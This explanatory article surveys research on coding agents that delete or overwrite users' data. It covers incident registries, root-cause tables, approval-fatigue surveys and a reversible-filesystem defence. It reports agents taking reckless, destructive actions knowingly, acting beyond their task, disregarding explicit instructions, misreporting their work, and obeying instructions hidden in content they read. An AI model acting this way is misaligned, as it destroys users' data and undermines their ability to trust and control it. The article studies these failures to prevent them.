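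In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model does "sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If they are right, not every such action is an honest mistake, and teaching a model which actions are wrong may not be enough to prevent them.

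Training as a remedy places responsibility on the model developer, because only the developer can do it, even though changing the agent seems to fit the account that blames the agent.

### Three collections of incidents

Researchers have tried to count incidents across all these products. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for reports before rebuilding incidents as simulations. They kept 199 incidents that they could in principle rebuild and in which an action chosen by an agent had caused harm or helped an attacker. Of these, 67 involved coding agents.

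Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about one a month to nearly eight. Incidents involving an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 did harm in real use, and most of the others came from vendors' own tests. Lost data was the most common result across all incidents that did harm in real use.

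Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, including court records, security advisories and the press. After merging duplicates among 602 candidates, they had 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person reviewed them all. More than half describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, nearly always without harming anyone. In 92 records an agent or other AI system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures harmed someone.

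Zhong and colleagues focused on files. Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most are bug reports on GitHub. They analysed the damage in 207 of them: 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. Deletions made up 39% and unwanted writing, such as replacing a file's contents, 44%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Confessions like the one Crane published were unusual. Where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and apologised in 21%.

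The three totals can't be added together because the collections overlap. For example, both the registry and Wang and colleagues' collection include Replit's deletion of Lemkin's data.

### What counts as the cause

Wang and colleagues assigned each incident a single root cause. The table shows their figures for coding agents and the parties each cause mainly points to.

| Root cause | Incidents | Who it points to |
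|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed instructions hidden in something it read | 27 | The attacker, and the vendor whose agent obeyed |
| It acted on the wrong target | 21 | The model developer, and whoever made the targets easy to confuse |
| It had power that nobody checked | 6 | Whoever granted the access without a limit or confirmation |
| It disregarded an explicit instruction | 6 | The model developer, and a vendor that didn't enforce the instruction |
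| It used a malicious or altered tool | 4 | The tool's supplier or an attacker |
| Its attempt to fix an error made things worse | 2 | The model developer |
| It went beyond its task | 1 | The model developer |

If a report gave several causes, the researchers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. For Grigorev's loss, that choice leaves out the missing state file and the permission checks he had switched off. The rule suits a study of how models behave, but it makes users look less involved than they were.

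Zhong and colleagues, who allowed several causes per report, found that the program around the model was a contributing cause in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105. Users mostly contributed by letting the agent act without approval (80 reports) or by approving a prompt that didn't explain what would happen (31). These figures support the vendor-design account, though the researchers were proposing a technical replacement for the existing protections and so had some reason to look for faults in them.

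Neither list of causes includes a missing backup. Both studies are about why the agent did harm, but Crane's critics asked why he couldn't undo it. The studies therefore can't settle whether users were at fault for lacking backups, which may be the strongest complaint against them.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

None of the three collections includes the number of tasks agents performed, which researchers would need to calculate a deletion rate. Reports can rise even as the rate falls. Suppose people give agents 10 million tasks in one year and report 20 deletions, then give them 100 million tasks the next year and report 100. Reports have risen fivefold, but the rate has halved, from two per million tasks to one.

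Use has certainly grown. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Even a doubling of users wouldn't by itself explain a sevenfold rise in monthly incidents. People may also be giving agents more work and reporting failures more often, and Wang and colleagues may have missed some older reports.

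Researchers can more easily find incidents that were publicized, so a founder with a large following appears in every collection, while a company that loses data privately and restores it from a backup may never appear in one. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, more than any other product, but it may have more users, or its users may file more public bug reports. Kumar and colleagues examined 336 registry records of language-based and similar AI systems that took an action, and 24% involved actual harm. The share rose to 40% when they removed the ten sources that supplied the most records.

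In the registry, actual harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those about systems that ask for approval. This difference doesn't show that asking prevented harm, because nearly all the records about systems that ask are researchers' demonstrations or disclosures, which rarely harm anyone. Even so, people could easily use it against users who switch off approvals.

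Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to measuring a rate because they started with ordinary work. They used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public, and found 16,118 occasions when a developer objected to something an agent did. About 90% made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Overall, problems became less frequent over time, but a growing share involved agents breaking explicit instructions or misreporting their work. The study misses any deletion that a developer didn't mention in the chat, and the model's severity ratings matched the human experts' only 64% of the time.

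Wang and colleagues' simulations expose every model to the same hazards, so comparing models doesn't require knowing how much each one is used. Across 63 recreated incidents, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for five other models. Some older or weaker models also repeated mistakes that those five had avoided. Even so, the five models erased the live records in about half of the runs that recreated Lemkin's shared database, but erased nothing when the tests used a temporary database instead. Replit's customers are therefore safer mainly because of the separate databases, since many current models would still make the original mistake.

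The risk of data loss in a single task has probably fallen since 2025, but not steadily. In OpenAI's own simulations, GPT-5.6 appeared to be worse than the model before it. The total number of losses has probably risen because people use agents so much more, so a vendor's claim that its agent has become safer can be true even if more of its customers lose data.

### Developers who know the risk

Wu and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that users can prevent losses by learning about the danger and taking more care, which is the obvious remedy if losses are mainly the user's fault. In August and September 2026, they recruited developers through social media, referrals and the research website Prolific. After discarding unreliable responses, they had 203 people who used coding agents. They asked how often each person approved seven types of action without close review, including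 running destructive commands.

Of the 201 people who answered a question about security or privacy, 147 knew of an incident or worrying practice involving agents, 46 reported no incident or concern, and eight fell into neither group. Among those who knew of a problem, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds of such approval were still about 2.8 times as high in the group that knew of a problem (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8).

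This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, since people who approve actions carelessly may have more incidents of their own to remember. People who give agents more freedom may also see more go wrong and check less. The question covered other problems besides lost data, such as passwords left in code, and people reported their own habits. Some may have had a good reason not to look closely, such as the agent working on a disposable copy.

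Among the developers surveyed, knowledge of the danger didn't go together with careful approval. But those who knew of incidents may once have been even more careless. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same developers before and after they learned of a loss.

Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review. Those working on systems where a failure could injure people or disrupt operations reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Overall, developers were most likely to skip close review when approving access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, a category that includes requests like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

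Defenders of users reply that the prompts cause this behaviour. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". In Anthropic's study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Many prompts also give the user very little information. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that followed a request to replace a word in a file. It showed a long line of shell code and an option never to be asked about that editing command again.

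Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many prompts people saw, so their survey can't confirm that fatigue was the reason. It does suggest that clearer information helps, because developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful people. But *Looks Fine to Me* also found that visible evidence matters, in an experiment where 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed. Even when they felt confident, they often missed faults that caused no visible failure, and a deletion awaiting approval hasn't caused one yet.

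Fatigue can excuse a careless approval late in a session, but it can't excuse the lack of a backup, because a company can set one up before the agent starts work.

Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system for Linux that offers all three. It stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the result. It also records what each command changed, so the agent can undo a mistake, and it prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

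The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent left them, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less.

With YoloFS, Tassos could have rejected the deletion of his drive after seeing the list of missing files, even if he hadn't understood the command. But YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, and can't reverse a request that an agent has already sent to another company's server.
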